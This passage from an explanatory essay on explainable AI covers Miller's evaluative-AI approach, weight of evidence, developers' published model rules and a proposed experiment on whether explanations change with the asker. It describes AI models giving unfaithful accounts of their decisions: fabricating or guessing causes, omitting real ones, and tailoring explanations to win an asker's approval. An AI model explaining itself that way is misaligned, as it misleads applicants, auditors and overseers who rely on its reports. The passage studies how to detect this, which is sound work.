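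In Miller's example, a doctor uses a tool to help diagnose a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The tool highlights the three most likely and lets the doctor explore each one. If the doctor picks basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour. It lists the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change as evidence against, and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor.

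Miller has partly revised an earlier emphasis on contrast. Miller now calls the usual contrastive explanation persuasive, because it gives reasons for the machine's choice and against the alternatives, but not reasons against the choice or for the alternatives. Miller still thinks explanations should be contrastive and selective, but wants people to be able to compare any two options and see the arguments against each.

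The argument for including negative evidence draws on Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal using a measure called weight of evidence. Its standard form for a piece of evidence $e$ and a hypothesis $h$ is

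$$\log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose that 60% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 20% of other lesions. Bleeding then has a weight of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ in favour of that diagnosis. If 10% of these carcinomas itch, compared with 20% of other lesions, itching has a weight of $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. If the two signs are independent within each group, their weights add up to about 0.41, so the two signs together raise the odds of basal cell carcinoma by half.

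People who received evidence in this way made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received either a recommendation or an explanation without a recommendation. Compared with people who received a recommendation, they were also slightly more likely to rely on the AI too little. These results concern the quality of decisions, not the faithfulness of explanations.

Evaluative AI reduces the problem of faithfulness but doesn't remove it. The tool gives the doctor no diagnosis that would need explaining, but someone could still ask why it left out four of the seven conditions, and the true answer would depend on the model. The evidence it presents could also be unfaithful. A tool that calculates weights can report the numbers it used, whereas a language model asked for evidence for and against each condition might write it from general knowledge and rank the conditions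 in some other way.

Miller recommends this approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. It would suit a loan officer but not Evan, who isn't making the decision. People may also ignore the evidence or resent the extra effort. At a talk Miller gave, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But in earlier experiments Miller cites, people least liked the methods that made them think before accepting an AI's advice, even though these methods slightly reduced over-reliance.

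### What developers' published rules contribute

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, limits how far they can tailor their responses to a user. In OpenAI's consumer products, such as ChatGPT, personalisation may override only the lowest level of rules, called guidelines, which include defaults such as not swearing. OpenAI encourages companies that build their own products on its models to follow this principle but doesn't require it, so it may not apply to a lender's chatbot.

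OpenAI also promises users of its consumer products transparency about "the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour, mainly by publishing the document. Evan can learn from it what the model is supposed to do, but not why it refused him. Some OpenAI models write a reasoning trace, but users can see at most a summary. OpenAI says it hides the full trace because it may contain content that breaks the rules and because competitors could benefit from it. Users therefore can't compare a tailored explanation with the full trace.

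Anthropic treats the constitution it wrote for its Claude models as the final authority on how they should behave. The document includes advice on balancing honesty with compassion and with protecting sensitive information. Tailored explanations often require the same balance. Compassion might lead a lender to use gentler words and tell Evan about his options before the reasons for the refusal, but under the conditions above, it would not justify replacing the real reason with a kinder one.

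Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that their models do not always follow the rules. Anthropic says it will report such failures, for example in the documents it publishes about each model. In OpenAI's own tests, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100 for compliance. Those tests covered every part of the rules that concerns text, so the overall score is weak evidence of whether models explain themselves faithfully.

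Rules about honesty also cannot give a model information it lacks. A model that is guessing why it refused Evan could obey a rule against lying and still cite the wrong cause. A rule like Grice's maxim of quality would forbid stating that guess as fact, because it also forbids claims without evidence.

### An experiment that varies the asker

None of the faithfulness tests described earlier compared how a model explains the same decision to different people. An experiment could do this by having a language model decide several hundred loan applications, then making four copies of each conversation right after the decision. The person asking why would be the applicant in one copy, an auditor in another and an engineer in the third, and would give no identity in the fourth. The asker's identity could not have influenced the decision, because the asker appears only after it.

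In the first part of the experiment, everyone would ask the same question with the same foil, so any differences would come from the asker's identity or from chance. Asking again as the same person would show how much the explanations vary by chance. In the second part, the askers would have different foils and knowledge, which should change the explanations even if the model is faithful. In the third part, some askers would mention a false suspicion, for example that the model refused the applicant for changing jobs.

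The researchers would find the real causes by changing one feature of each application at a time and rerunning the model, perhaps 50 times per change. They could then measure how often each explanation cited something that had no influence, left out a cause relevant to the contrast, contradicted another version or recommended a change that didn't work. If they expected fabrications to rise from 20% of explanations for one asker to 30% for another, and used separate applications for each asker, they would need about 290 applications per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

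The pattern of errors would help distinguish the possible causes of unfaithful explanations:

| If the model mainly | Omissions | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| Selects from causes it can access | Vary with the asker's question and knowledge | Rare for every asker |
| Guesses from general knowledge | Include unexpected causes, whoever asks | Common for every asker |
| Tries to win approval | Include causes the asker would dislike | More common when the asker suggests a false cause |

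A model could do more than one of these things, so the results might be mixed. The researchers should also have a second model explain the first model's decisions to the same askers, to test whether the first has information about itself that the second lacks.

The experiment would also need human readers, because whether an omission misleads someone depends on what they infer from it. People in each role could read their version and predict the model's decisions on related applications. A reader of the letter about Evan's income would probably predict, wrongly, that the lender would refuse someone with the same income and years in the job but a different postcode.
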